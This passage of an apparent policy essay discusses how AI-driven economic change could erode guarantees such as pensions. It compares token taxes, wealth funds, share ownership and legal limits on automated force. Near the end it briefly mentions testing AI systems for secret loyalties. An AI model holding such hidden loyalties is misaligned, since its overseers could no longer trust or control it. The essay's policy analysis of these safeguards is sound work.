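Michigan's constitution similarly promised that pension benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired", as Bridge Michigan's *Retirees sweat as courts weigh cuts to pension and health care* reports. But Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and on 3 December a federal judge allowed the city to cut pensions. The judge reasoned that federal bankruptcy law lets a debtor break contracts, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Associated Press (2016) reported that thousands of retired workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases, and that an appeals court rejected their challenge in October 2016. Losing the increases probably cost them more than the 4.5% cut, because if prices rise by 2%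 a year, a pension that never increases loses a third of its value in 20 years.

Detroit's pensioners relied partly on other people's generosity to limit the cuts to their pensions. Taxpayers, charities and private donors put $816 million into a fund for this purpose when the pension schemes were $1.88 billion short, according to Bond Case Briefs (2016).

The two pension promises were similar, but US cities can declare bankruptcy and states cannot. Illinois officials obeyed their court, while Detroit's pensioners lost because federal bankruptcy law ranks above a state constitution. A guarantee therefore depends on the highest authority that can override it. If a national government broke its own guarantee and controlled an automated army, there might be no higher authority able to stop it.

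### Payments, property and vetoes

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would give people money. Fewer would give them something that they could withhold.

| Proposal | What people would hold | How they could lose it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital taxes that fund a basic income | A payment | A new law or budget | Investors may build less or move |
| Token taxes | Public services or a payment | A new law or budget | Hard to collect on AI that firms run themselves |
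| Public wealth fund | A claim on the fund's income | Politicians divert the income | The government controls the assets |
| Individual ownership of AI capital | Property and, in some cases, votes in companies | They sell, or courts stop protecting them | Small owners have little say |
| Legal limits on automated force | A check on whoever commands it | Rulers ignore or repeal the limits | A less restrained rival could gain an advantage |

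Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these and other economic policies. They reason that AI software is easy to copy but needs chips and robots to act, so nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned that hardware. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are spreading ownership of the hardware and taxing it to fund a basic income that rises with capital income. Both could give a family the same amount of money, but ownership would better protect the family's bargaining power, because a government can stop a basic income by changing one line of a budget but would have to confiscate property to take away the hardware.

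Capital taxes may also reduce household income by more than they raise. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, cites an International Monetary Fund study of British households in which a 15% tax on capital income reduced total household income by more than twice the revenue. Dorrell adds that the trade-off might still be worthwhile if many people had lost their jobs. A government that depended on a few technology companies for its revenue might also become accountable to them instead of to its voters.

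Countries without AI companies have a further problem, because the profits are made abroad. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, it makes no difference to a country's people whether the income from AI goes to foreign owners or is kept by an AI system. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on sales of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and providers charge for. The provider would owe the tax to the country where the customer was, so Kenya could collect tax when customers there used an American model.

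Under the proposed tax on tokens, companies that rent out computing power would check token counts for the government. They would first test the provider's count from outside, then fall back on a standard rate, and finally inspect the model. The same sentence uses different numbers of tokens in different languages, so each language needs its own rate. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who run models on their own machines would be hard to tax, and that the leading AI countries might block the tax.

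Another gap is that the tax, to avoid discouraging investment, would apply only to AI services that consumers buy and not to those that businesses use. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used to do their work. The tax could raise money from consumer chatbots, but it would do little to replace the income tax that the accountants used to pay.

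A public wealth fund would be harder to dismantle than a yearly tax. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the principal of the state's oil fund from being spent. A government could protect the income too, and let residents elect the managers. But Alaska already owned its oil, whereas a government would have to buy shares in AI companies or take them as tax. A government that owned much of the industry would also profit from it, and so might be reluctant to regulate it.

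Owning shares directly gives people more control, but a government can seize shares. Hadshar argues that labour is different because nobody can seize it. Poor owners may also sell their shares when they need cash. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, but many people sold theirs cheaply, and insiders and investors gained control of large companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the shares would then be more like a pension whose terms the government sets.

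Growiec and colleagues also include permits for computing power and robots in their survey. If a state gave such permits to its citizens, and companies had to rent them every year, people would again have something that companies needed. They could refuse together to rent them out, as workers refuse to work in a strike. But companies would need the permits only because the law required them, so people would have this power only as long as the state enforced the law against those companies.

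Limits on automated force would not give people an income, but every other protection depends on them. Militaries could train their systems to obey the law above any official, and require approval from several independent people before using them against civilians. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that each could verify, which would partly answer the objection about rivals. On surveillance, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends emergency powers that expire automatically and independent boards that can revoke permission to use a system.

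Some safeguards shift power from one group to another. Hadshar's example is testing AI systems for secret loyalties. The tests might stop a company from seizing power, but they could also stop a well-meaning company from disabling systems that a government was abusing. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a court or parliament could check what the president's systems were doing. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

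### What to settle early

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Elections may also become a weaker check if AI transforms the economy several times between them. On this view, governments should adopt protections now, even flawed ones, because people may lack the power to demand them later.

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which measures will be needed. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the right tax on workers who gain from AI depends on its aim. To keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the rate should first rise and later fall, because the economy eventually grows so much that a small share of the winners' pay is enough. To share the gains equally, the rate should keep rising. A rate fixed in a constitution would eventually be wrong for either aim.

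Jackson and Kanik find that when one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers it displaces, and only later become large enough. A law that relied on those profits alone could not fully compensate the first people to lose their jobs.

If an AI system permanently enforced a promise to pay people, such as a dividend or a pension, later generations could not correct the mistakes in it. Delegates to Alaska's constitutional convention saw this problem in reserving revenue for fixed purposes, which they thought was "a fiscal evil" because elected politicians could then no longer decide how to spend the money. Many of Alaska's current legislators consider the state's dividend formula unaffordable, and Illinois may not reduce the pensions it has promised, even in a crisis.

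Some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. If a token tax is too high, the country loses some investment until the government lowers the tax in the next budget. But if one person gains control of an automated police force, voters may lose their influence over the government. This is a strong reason to decide early what limits to place on automated force and who can change them, while leaving tax rates and the size of payments open to revision. For example, a constitution could require a vote of all residents before politicians cut a dividend, without fixing the size of the dividend.
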